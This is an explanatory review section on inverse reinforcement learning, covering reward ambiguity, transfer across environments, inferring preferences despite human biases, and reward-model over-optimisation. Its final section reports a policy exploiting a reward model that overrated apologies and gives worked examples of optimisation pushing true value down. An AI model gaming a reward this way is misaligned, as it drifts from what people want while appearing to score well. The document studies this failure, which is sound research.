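Under both rewards, opening the red door and charging earns 10 points in total, and opening the blue door earns nothing. The two rewards therefore predict the same behaviour in this building, however long we watch.

In a second building, the red door leads to the empty room and the blue door to the charger. A robot with the original reward opens the blue door, but a robot that has stored "10 points for opening the red door" opens the red one and never charges. The shaped reward includes part of the first building's layout, which is wrong for the second building. Fu and colleagues use this kind of example to explain why IRL can work well in the environment where the demonstrations were collected but fail in others.

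### Ambiguity matters only for some uses

Whether it matters that several rewards fit depends on what the engineer wants to do with the answer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this observation into a general test. Let f(R) be the data that people with reward R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever the engineer wants to calculate from the reward. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of rewards,

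f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In the toll example, f(R) is the share of drivers who pay $2 to save 10 minutes. The test succeeds if g(R) is the share who would pay $4 to save 20 minutes, but fails if g(R) is the share who would pay $6 to save 10.

When the environment stays the same and the engineer only wants the best policy, most kinds of data identify the reward well enough. Potential shaping is harmless in this case because it never changes which policy is best. This is why Abbeel and Ng could match a driver's performance without finding the driver's true reward.

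The test is much harder to pass when the environment changes. The same behaviour is consistent with different potential shaping terms, and also with different ways of dividing a reward among the possible results of an action. The commuter in the earlier example can take a road, worth −3 points, or try for a ferry that she catches half the time. Catching the ferry is worth −1 and missing it −12, so trying for it is worth −6.5 on average.

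A reward of −13 for catching the ferry and 0 for missing it also averages −6.5, so it fits the same behaviour, but it implies that commuters prefer missing the ferry to catching it. If a new timetable raises the chance of catching it to 90%, the ferry is worth −2.1 on average under the sensible reward, and 71% of commuters would take it, whereas under the strange reward it is worth −11.7 and almost nobody would.

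Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of an action's results change in a new environment, reward functions that fit all the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any expected reward there. They conclude that demonstrations from one environment can't guarantee good results in another.

This theorem allows the reward to depend in any way on the result of each action. An engineer who assumes that each minute lowers the reward by the same amount on the road, at the dock and on the ferry rules out the strange reward. The forecast for the new timetable then depends on that assumption as well as on the data.

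Comparisons can settle some questions that demonstrations leave open. The robot's owner could compare a short clip of the robot opening the red door with one of it charging. She should prefer the charging clip under the original reward and the door clip under the shaped reward. If people compare clips of every length and their mistakes follow the Boltzmann model, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. Comparisons of complete runs from the starting point are less informative, because potential shaping can still go undetected.

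People who never made mistakes would reveal less about their preferences. A commuter who always compares correctly shows that she prefers catching the ferry to taking the road, and taking the road to missing the ferry. We cannot infer from that order whether she would give up the road for a 50% chance of catching the ferry. If she sometimes makes mistakes, and makes more of them when two outcomes are close in value, the frequency of her mistakes shows how far apart the outcomes are. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the mistakes and on unlimited data.

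### Watching people in more than one environment

In the robot example, one demonstration in the second building would be enough to rule out the shaped reward, because the demonstrator would open the blue door, which that reward fails to predict. More generally, a change to the reward that has no visible effect in one environment often has one in another. Earlier researchers proved that if a learner knows exactly how a demonstrator behaves in two suitably different environments, it can determine the reward up to a constant.

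*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows with a small example that "exactly" is a demanding condition. The example has two situations, 0 and 1, and two actions. The demonstrator wants to be in situation 1. In the first environment, the next situation is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does, so the demonstrator picks actions at random. In the second environment, one action taken in situation 0 makes the demonstrator slightly more likely, by β, to stay there.

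These two environments satisfy the mathematical condition for determining the reward, however small β is. But if β is 0.01, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who wants to be in situation 1 chooses the worse action about 49.8% of the time, while one who wants to avoid situation 1 chooses that same action about 50.2% of the time. Telling the two demonstrators apart with reasonable confidence would take about 50,000 observed choices. With fewer, a learner could easily infer a reward with the wrong sign, and a policy trained on that reward would do very badly in a third environment where the actions have large effects.

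Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much two environments differ. If the two environments differ enough, a reward that approximately explains the behaviour in both will work in any environment. They also prove that a reward learned in a single environment carries over to others that differ only slightly.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested how much varied environments help and whether the learner should choose them. They generated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 situations and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, then tested it in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst shortfall in reward, multiplied by 100. In an "even" set, the environments all differ from each other about equally, while in an "uneven"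 set some are much more alike than others.

| Method | Environments in the data | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Imitation designed for varied environments | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, taking environments in turn | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, choosing the most informative environment | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |

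With data from only one environment, inferring a reward through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) did worse than copying the demonstrator. In the even set, varied data helped far more than the choice between copying and IRL, since it reduced even copying's worst shortfall by about two thirds. In the uneven set, IRL that took the environments in turn had almost no advantage over copying trained in one environment, because many demonstrations repeated what earlier ones had shown. IRL was clearly better only when the learner chose where to watch the demonstrator.

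The comparison favours IRL in one respect, because Villin and colleagues let the IRL methods calculate a new policy for each test environment, while the imitation methods had to use the same policy everywhere. The demonstrator was also a program that followed the model of behaviour exactly, with a known amount of randomness, which no group of people would do.

In another test, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with three possible goals. By choosing the most informative mazes, it learned as much from 20 demonstrations as from 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze the demonstrator wanders at random, which reveals something about its goals that a successful demonstration would not, namely that it prefers none of the squares it can reach.

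### Restricting the reward: the disabled ant

If engineers have demonstrations from only one environment, they can restrict the kinds of reward the learner can infer. For the robot, they might allow rewards for being in a room but not for opening a door. The learner then has to assign the 10 points to the charger room instead of the red door, and that reward is still correct after the doors change.

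Adversarial IRL, which separates the reward from the value of what follows, can restrict the learned reward to depend only on the situation. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the situation, a learned reward that works under every possible set of transition rules must do so too. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies which environments allow the method to find such a reward, and states the condition in terms of the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities.

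Fu and colleagues tested the restriction in two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent learned to reach a goal by going round the left side of a wall, and then had to go round the right side. In the second, the demonstrations showed a four-legged robot, called an ant, running forwards with all its legs working. For the test, they shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it could no longer run as before.

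| What the learner took to the new environment | Maze score | Disabled ant score |
|---|---|---|
| A policy copied with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| An inferred reward for situations and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| An inferred reward for situations only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| The true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the restricted reward worked almost as well as the true one. With the disabled ant, it closed about half of the gap in performance between the copied policy and the true reward. The ant learned to face the way it was going and crawl with its hind legs, which it had never seen the demonstrator do. The unrestricted reward was almost useless in both tasks because it rewarded repeating actions that no longer worked.

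These results are good evidence that an inferred reward can carry over when copied behaviour doesn't. However, the agents with a reward also practised in the new environment, while the copied policy had no further training. Part of the advantage therefore comes from reinforcement learning, although an agent can't practise usefully without some kind of reward. The demonstrator was again a program whose true reward the learner couldn't see, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would infer a person's goals.

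The restriction can also hurt performance. When Fu and colleagues tested imitation in an unchanged environment, the restricted reward led to a score of 891.9 on a running task called Half-Cheetah, compared with 1,839.8 for the unrestricted reward. This may be because rewards in such tasks often include a penalty for effort, which depends on the action. An engineer needs to know something about the demonstrator's goals to tell which restriction is safe.

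### Averaging over every reward that fits

Suppose the engineer has data from only one environment and doesn't want to make further assumptions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that most IRL methods then arbitrarily pick one of the rewards that fit the data, which is too optimistic. Preparing for the worst of these rewards can be too cautious. They suggest using the average of the fitting rewards instead.

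Infinitely many rewards fit the data, and some contain arbitrarily large numbers, so Lazzati and Metelli have to set limits before they can take an average. They show that the obvious limits, such as keeping every reward between −1 and 1, make some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen the data. They limit the long-term values instead, which gives each policy the same weight.

The average then has a surprisingly simple formula. In the maximum-entropy model, every fitting reward has the form

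r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · (average V(s′)),

where π is the demonstrator's policy and V can be any function of the situation. The limits treat V and −V alike, so when we average over all the fitting rewards, the terms with V cancel. The average is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s).

This is the demonstrator's policy written as a reward. In the robot example, it gives the highest reward for opening the red door, because the demonstrator usually opened it. The result is similar if we assume the demonstrator always acts as well as possible. In the situations the demonstrator visited, the average then gives one point for each demonstrated action and none for any other.

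Lazzati and Metelli tried the method in small grid worlds. In the new environment, each arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. The agent still tended to repeat the demonstrated actions in the squares where it had seen them.

They acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had already considered this reward and found that it can fail in new environments, but argue that it minimises the average error when no other information is available. If so, an engineer who makes no assumptions about the reward ends up with something close to imitation. Any better forecast requires more varied data or knowledge about what people are likely to want.

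### The economists' version of the problem

Economists have dealt with the same problem for decades, because governments want to know how people will respond to untried policies. In what became known as the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to these responses, since people change their behaviour when policy changes. For example, a government might notice that unemployment is low in years of high inflation, and try to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. But once workers expect prices to rise, they ask for higher wages, and the old pattern may disappear.

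Many economists responded by building "structural" models, which estimate people's preferences and then calculate what they would choose under the new policy. This approach is very close to IRL, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention structural estimation as another name for it. The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust a clone after a policy change, but it does not guarantee that anyone can recover the preferences.

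*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) studies people or firms that make a series of choices, such as whether to stay in a market. These choices do not determine the payoffs (economists' word for rewards) unless the researcher makes further assumptions. But the paper shows that some "what if" questions have the same answer under every set of payoffs that fits the data.

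A simplified example shows why. Suppose 73% of shop owners stay in business each year and the rest close and sell their equipment. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, staying must be worth about one point more than closing. If the government gives everyone who stays a subsidy worth 0.5 points, the difference rises to 1.5, and the predicted share who stay rises to 82%. We can calculate this without knowing what either option is worth by itself.

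Now suppose the government introduces a tax that halves the value of staying. If staying was worth 1 and closing 0, the difference falls to 0.5 and 62% stay. If staying was worth 3 and closing 2, the difference becomes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and 38% stay. Both pairs of payoffs fit the old data, so the researcher would need other information, such as the price of used shop equipment, to tell which forecast is right.

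Kalouptsidi and colleagues give general conditions for separating questions like these, including ones about taking options away from people. They apply the conditions to firms entering and leaving a market and to farmland use.

When the data do not give a single answer, they may still narrow the range of possible answers. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) reports that choice data exactly answer only a narrow set of counterfactual questions in these models. For the rest, it calculates upper and lower bounds and shows how mild assumptions can tighten them.

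In the toll example, if we assume only that drivers do not enjoy paying, the share who would pay $6 could be anything up to 73%. If other evidence shows that they value their time at between $18 and $30 an hour, the share must be between 5% and 42%. That range is wide, but a city that needs at least half of its drivers to pay would know the plan will fail. The city would not learn this from an IRL program that returned the first row of the table.

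### Predicting people in new experiments without a reward

A language model called Centaur challenges the assumption, made at the start of this section, that behaviour is hard to predict in new circumstances unless we know the goals behind it. Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced it in 2025. They used behaviour cloning, with no separate reward function, to fine-tune an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice.

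Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing models from psychology. It also generalised to experiments with a different cover story or a changed structure, and to kinds of task absent from its training data.

Psychologists often use a "two-step" task to study how people learn from rewards. A participant's first choice usually leads to one of two places, but occasionally to the other. The participant then picks an option there, and the chance of winning changes over time. When the first choice leads to the less likely place and the participant wins there, some people repeat that choice. Others take the structure of the task into account and switch, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to the place where they won.

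*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's average loss when predicting people in this task is 0.51, which corresponds to giving each actual choice a probability of about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. When Centaur played the task by itself, its strategies varied much as people's did, with some runs resembling each of the two groups and others in between. Using one reward and one level of randomness for everyone would probably miss these differences.

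Critics dispute what this success means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a category error to describe Centaur as a model of cognition, because Centaur offers no mechanism for how people make choices. It adds that the same approach could fit data from any kind of behaviour, including non-human behaviour. The paper describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

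This criticism affects how far we should trust Centaur's predictions when circumstances change. It does not make the predictions less accurate, and someone who only wants a forecast might not care about the mechanism. Centaur learned from 160 experiments, so its training data included evidence of how people's choices depend on their circumstances. The imitation method that Villin and colleagues trained in several environments had a similar advantage. Centaur's success does not show that a clone of drivers who have only faced a $2 toll could predict what they would do at $6.

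An explicit reward also has uses that a prediction does not. With separate weights for time and money, an engineer can calculate what would happen if drivers valued their time twice as much, or search for a road layout that would suit them better than any existing one. Centaur could predict which of two routes a driver would take, but its prediction would include the driver's mistakes, and a planner would still need a way to decide which route was better for her.

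## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. The same moves could fit either explanation, so anyone who infers a reward from behaviour has to assume something about how well the person pursues it.

Most IRL methods assume either that people always choose the best action or that they are Boltzmann-rational, so that their mistakes are random and serious ones are rare. But many human mistakes follow a pattern. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A program that assumed she planned well might infer that she likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. More likely, she underestimated how long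 the work would take, as people often do.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair, made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's policy is then

π = p(R).

A learner that knows π has to work out both p and R. This is a little like trying to find two numbers when we know only that their product is 12. They could be 3 and 4, 1 and 12, or −3 and −4.

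### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann make the learner's task as easy as they can by assuming that it already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

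Three explanations of this kind fit any behaviour whatsoever. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and moves out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | She wanted to make exactly those moves |
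| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | She hated each of those moves and always does what she hates |

A sensible explanation of the player's moves also has an exact opposite that fits them equally well. Suppose she wants to win but tends to overlook attacks by knights. If we reverse the sign of her reward and give her a planner that reverses it again before using it, she makes the same moves. In this second explanation, she wants to lose but plays as if she wanted to win and overlooked attacks by knights.

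A machine designed to help people would act very differently depending on which of these explanations it used. The usual measure of the harm from using the wrong one is regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever the machine does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

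Suppose a machine must press one of two buttons. One is worth 1 point to the person and the other −1, but the machine has no information about which is which. Pressing the wrong button has a regret of 2, the largest possible. Choosing by coin toss has an average regret of 1, and no other strategy has a lower average regret in the worst case. If every reward function is still possible after the machine observes the person's behavior, the observations don't reduce this worst-case regret.

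If a demonstrator is perfectly rational, observing them in enough different environments can remove most of the ambiguity about their reward. If their rationality is unknown, observing more environments can't show whether they are maximizing a reward or minimizing its negative, because both produce the same behaviour in every environment.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument goes roughly like this:

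1. Running a planner on its reward produces the person's behaviour. A pair that fits the behaviour therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Each degenerate explanation consists of the behaviour plus a few short instructions, such as "give one point for every action that matches".
3. The degenerate explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. The opposite of the sensible explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible one.
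5. The sensible explanation is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

The first four steps assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the sensible explanation. The fifth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human mistakes would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what counts as rational and may change their minds about it. Someone who knew all of a person's behaviour would still have to settle such questions.

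If the fifth step were wrong, the sensible explanation might be as simple as the degenerate ones, but Occam's razor still wouldn't favour it over its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the three degenerate explanations, but not artificial ones that divide the complexity between the two.

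Favoring simple theories is more useful for prediction than for separating what people want from the mistakes they make, because a theory that is simple but wrong will eventually make a wrong prediction. The competing explanations of a person's wants and mistakes all make the same predictions, so no future observation will correct a bad choice between them.

### What has to come from outside the data

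Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's rewards or planners that it can't get from observation. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about each other's motives and so must already share some assumptions of this kind.

Some of these assumptions are hardly controversial. If we assume that people want something and generally act in ways that help them get it, we can rule out the player who wants nothing, the one who always does what she hates, and the one who wants to lose. But the player who wanted to make exactly those moves fits this assumption, since by her own standard she never makes a mistake. To rule her out, we must assume that people sometimes act against their own wishes, and then decide when they do. Uncontroversial assumptions therefore rule out the theorem's most absurd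 examples but don't settle ordinary disputes, such as whether a smoker really wants to quit.

The theorem still applies if we ask the smoker what she wants, because a complete policy already includes her answer to any question. Her answer is evidence only if we assume that she understands her own wishes and reports them honestly. Most people would accept that assumption for a question such as "Were you trying to win?", and it is enough to reject the reversed explanation. It is less safe for subtler questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

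Even a rational person's behaviour can be ambiguous if we don't know what she believes. In another example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob is unlikely to have four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his is better. We might be able to tell which if we could see how she made her estimate, but somebody would first have to work out what the processes in her brain represent.

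### The doughnut shop and the café

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show how much an assumption about mistakes can change the inferred reward. In their example, a person walks to lunch in a small town with doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. She gives less weight to rewards that are further away, multiplying a reward that is d steps in the future by

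1 / (1 + kd),

where k sets how impatient she is. People who discount in this way can reverse their choices as time passes. They may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

Suppose k is 1. A doughnut is worth 10 points when she eats it and −9 points one step later, when she regrets it. Lunch at the café is worth 6 points. The doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps beyond it.

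| | Total without discounting | Value when she sets out | Value at the door of the doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 1 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| Café | 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

She sets out for the café, but when she reaches the doughnut shop she goes in. If she knows this about herself, she may take a longer route that avoids the shop. With a detour of seven steps, the café is worth 6/8 = 0.75 when she sets out, which is more than the doughnut she would otherwise eat.

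Now suppose we watch three lunches. She eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. A Boltzmann-rational model that compares only the two meals fits best when doughnuts are worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 points more than the café, and it treats the café visit as a random mistake. If she keeps eating doughnuts two times out of three, more data will only strengthen this conclusion.

Evans and colleagues' model allows for temptation as well as random mistakes. From three similar lunches, it gives a probability of 0.59 that the woman prefers the café. Her detour is important evidence, since someone who preferred doughnuts would have little reason to walk further to avoid them. When Evans and colleagues showed the same lunches to 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven points, so this is consistent with an even split.

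The result also depends on what we mean by "prefers". Evans and colleagues use the total without discounting, so they count her impatience as a mistake. Someone else could argue that her real preference is what she wants at the door. We couldn't settle this by observing more lunches.

Other explanations are possible. In another experiment, people had to explain a similar walk that ended at a doughnut shop, without any information about the person's history or knowledge. They suggested that she hadn't known about a nearer shop, or that she liked this one better, more often than they suggested that she had given in to temptation.

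Known biases can even make a reward easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole no matter which of two rewards is larger, so her path doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner along with the reward. They generated small mazes in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards, and simulated demonstrators with different biases. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and others were too confident or too cautious. Each also had a version that sometimes acted at random.

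They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in every maze. This assumption is not enough alone, because the reversed explanation also uses a single planner everywhere, so they tried two additional assumptions. In one version, the learner was given the rewards in 7,000 mazes, used them to learn the planner, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, the learner was given no rewards, but its planner started out nearly optimal and then adapted to the demonstrations.

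The table shows how much of the possible reward an agent earned by planning well with the inferred reward, averaged over all the demonstrators.

| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a nearly optimal start | 86.4% |
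| Planner learned without either assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem occurs in practice. Without an additional assumption, the learner inferred an almost useless reward but was the best at predicting behaviour. Choosing a method by its predictions would therefore have meant picking the one with the worst reward. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, this learner predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started from a nearly optimal planner.

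Learning the planner also introduced error, because the neural network planned only approximately. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning calculation led to 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. But the same calculation led to only 8.7% when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. Shah and colleagues suggest combining learning with what psychologists know about human biases. They did not test the method on people.

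In an interview with Shah on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan pointed out that economists can sometimes come close to knowing the rewards in thousands of tasks by paying people in lottery tickets. If people want to win, two tickets are worth twice as much as one, because they double the chance of winning. Researchers could study how people plan when playing for tickets, though they would still have to assume that people plan the same way when they want something else.

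### How wrong can the model of people be?

Since no model of human mistakes will be exactly right, it matters how much error is tolerable. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this question for a learner with unlimited data. The learner assumes that people turn rewards into behaviour by a rule f, when they really use a different rule g. If the true reward is R\*, the learner finds a reward R′ for which

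f(R′) = g(R\*).

Skalse and Abate ask whether R′ and R\* agree about which policies are best, and whether they rank all policies in the same order.

If the learner assumes that people always act optimally, any error in that assumption can lead it to infer the wrong reward function. It is safer to assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, because the learner then still identifies the best policies correctly as long as people take the best action more often than any other in every situation. But it ranks all policies correctly only if its sole error is in how random it assumes people's choices are.

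Suppose 70% of drivers take route A, 10% take route B, and 20% take route C. A is the best route, and B is better than C, but fewer drivers know about B. A Boltzmann-rational model fitted to these choices correctly ranks A highest, but it assigns C a reward ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than B's. This error does no harm while A is open, but if A closes, the system will send everyone along C instead of B.

The person who eats doughnuts two times out of three doesn't meet even the weaker condition, if we accept that the café is better for her. In general, the Boltzmann-rational model works for mistakes that people make less often than the better choice, but not for mistakes they usually make.

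None of the standard models can guarantee the correct optimal policies if the learner is wrong about how people discount the future. Suppose someone takes a treat now instead of 10 points one step later. If she halves the value of a reward for each step of delay, the treat must be worth more than 5 points to her. A learner that assumes she subtracts only a tenth per step will conclude that it is worth more than 9. If its true value is 6, the learner will wrongly give her the treat over 8 immediate points. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The same problem arises if the learner is wrong about what people's actions lead to.

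These results require exact agreement about the best policies or the ranking. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct answer, but they leave that case for later work.

### Demonstrators who know only part of the task

More recent work replaces the assumption that people are nearly optimal with weaker ones. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only that the engineer can put an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward. If a driver is at most 2 points short, the learner can reject every reward under which she would be 5 points short. It keeps only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit.

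They tested this in a grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the highest possible score under the inferred reward, where zero is perfect. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced this shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043 for their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for a maximum-entropy method. The maximum-entropy method gives more reward to what people do often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal.

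Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the model scored a perfect answer above a slightly wrong one 75.2% of the time. The limits are still assumptions from outside the data. Limits that are too strict can exclude the true reward, and limits that are too loose exclude very little. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting them by trial and error.

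Other demonstrators choose badly at first because they are still learning what they like. Someone might try many kinds of film before settling on thrillers, for example. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume that such a person's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as she does by recommending whatever she chose last time. But no method can guarantee learning how much she likes each option. If she ends up watching thrillers, an observer can tell that she likes them best, but not whether she likes comedies nearly as much. To recover those values, Abdel Sadek and colleagues need the stronger assumption that her choices become Boltzmann-rational as she learns.

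An assumption about what makes behaviour worse can also help. In *SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) train robots to play capture the flag using games played by unskilled people. They clone the players, add different amounts of randomness to the clone, and assume that more randomness makes it play worse. They then learn a reward that ranks the less random games higher, and reinforcement learning can search for play that scores higher still. The assumption rules out the explanation that the players want the opposite of what they do, because random moves would then usually improve their play. To catch cases where the assumption fails, they discard comparisons that contradict the game's own score, so someone must also define success.

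### Copying the mistakes along with everything else

Imitation learning avoids this problem because it doesn't require a theory of why people act as they do. But a model trained to imitate the person at lunch buys doughnuts two times out of three, or every time if an engineer sets it to take the most likely action.

Inferring a reward can be better or worse than copying her. The Boltzmann-rational model assigns doughnuts the higher reward, so an agent that pursues that reward also buys them every time, and will walk further to get them. With a model that correctly allows for temptation, the agent goes to the café, an improvement over copying that comes entirely from the theory of her mistakes.

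In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano argues that a more accurate model of an expert is always better if a machine only has to match the expert, but that even a perfect model leads only to perfect mimicry. To do better than the expert, the machine must identify which parts of the expert's behaviour are mistakes and discard them, so Christiano calls the model of mistakes "the main affair".

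He also doubts that such a model would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary training can't supply it, because better predictions don't show which behaviour was a mistake. Asking what the human brain is optimising isn't enough either, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their values.

Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks, such as driving, where people behave fairly rationally. He expects these models to fail for tasks like designing a city or running a company. A driving company may only need to assume that most drivers want to arrive soon and avoid crashes, and that they sometimes brake too late. But the doughnut problem could come up every day for an assistant that plans someone's meals.

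## The risks of copying people and of optimising an inferred reward

A meal-planning assistant that copies its user will buy doughnuts about as often as she does. If the assistant instead optimises an inferred reward that overvalues sugar, it could order syrup for every meal, which she has never done.

Most of an imitator's mistakes are either mistakes that people already make or clumsy actions in situations its data did not cover. An optimiser can also make mistakes that nobody has made before, because it searches for the actions with the highest scores, and those may be the ones that the reward model overrates most.

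### Over-optimisation

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and continued until its training collapsed.

This can happen even when the reward model is usually right, as an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows. Suppose a chatbot gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time, and an empty apology 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. It ranks the two common answers correctly and overrates the rare one. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score / λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

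| λ | Share of apologies | Average score | Average true value | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.74 | 0.56 | 2.26 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3.91 |

At first, good answers replace mediocre ones and the true value rises. Over-optimisation begins when apologies replace the good answers, and the true value falls while the score keeps rising.

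The last column shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new policy has moved from an old one:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(a) · ln(new(a) / old(a)), summed over all actions a.

The divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and it is zero if the policies are identical. In the bottom row, the new policy always apologises and the old one apologised 2% of the time, so the divergence is ln(1 / 0.02) ≈ 3.91 nats.

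Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Human judgements were too expensive, so a large reward model took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of the labels, and the researchers optimised policies against the smaller models. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed

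d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers, and falls back to its starting value at d = 4. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

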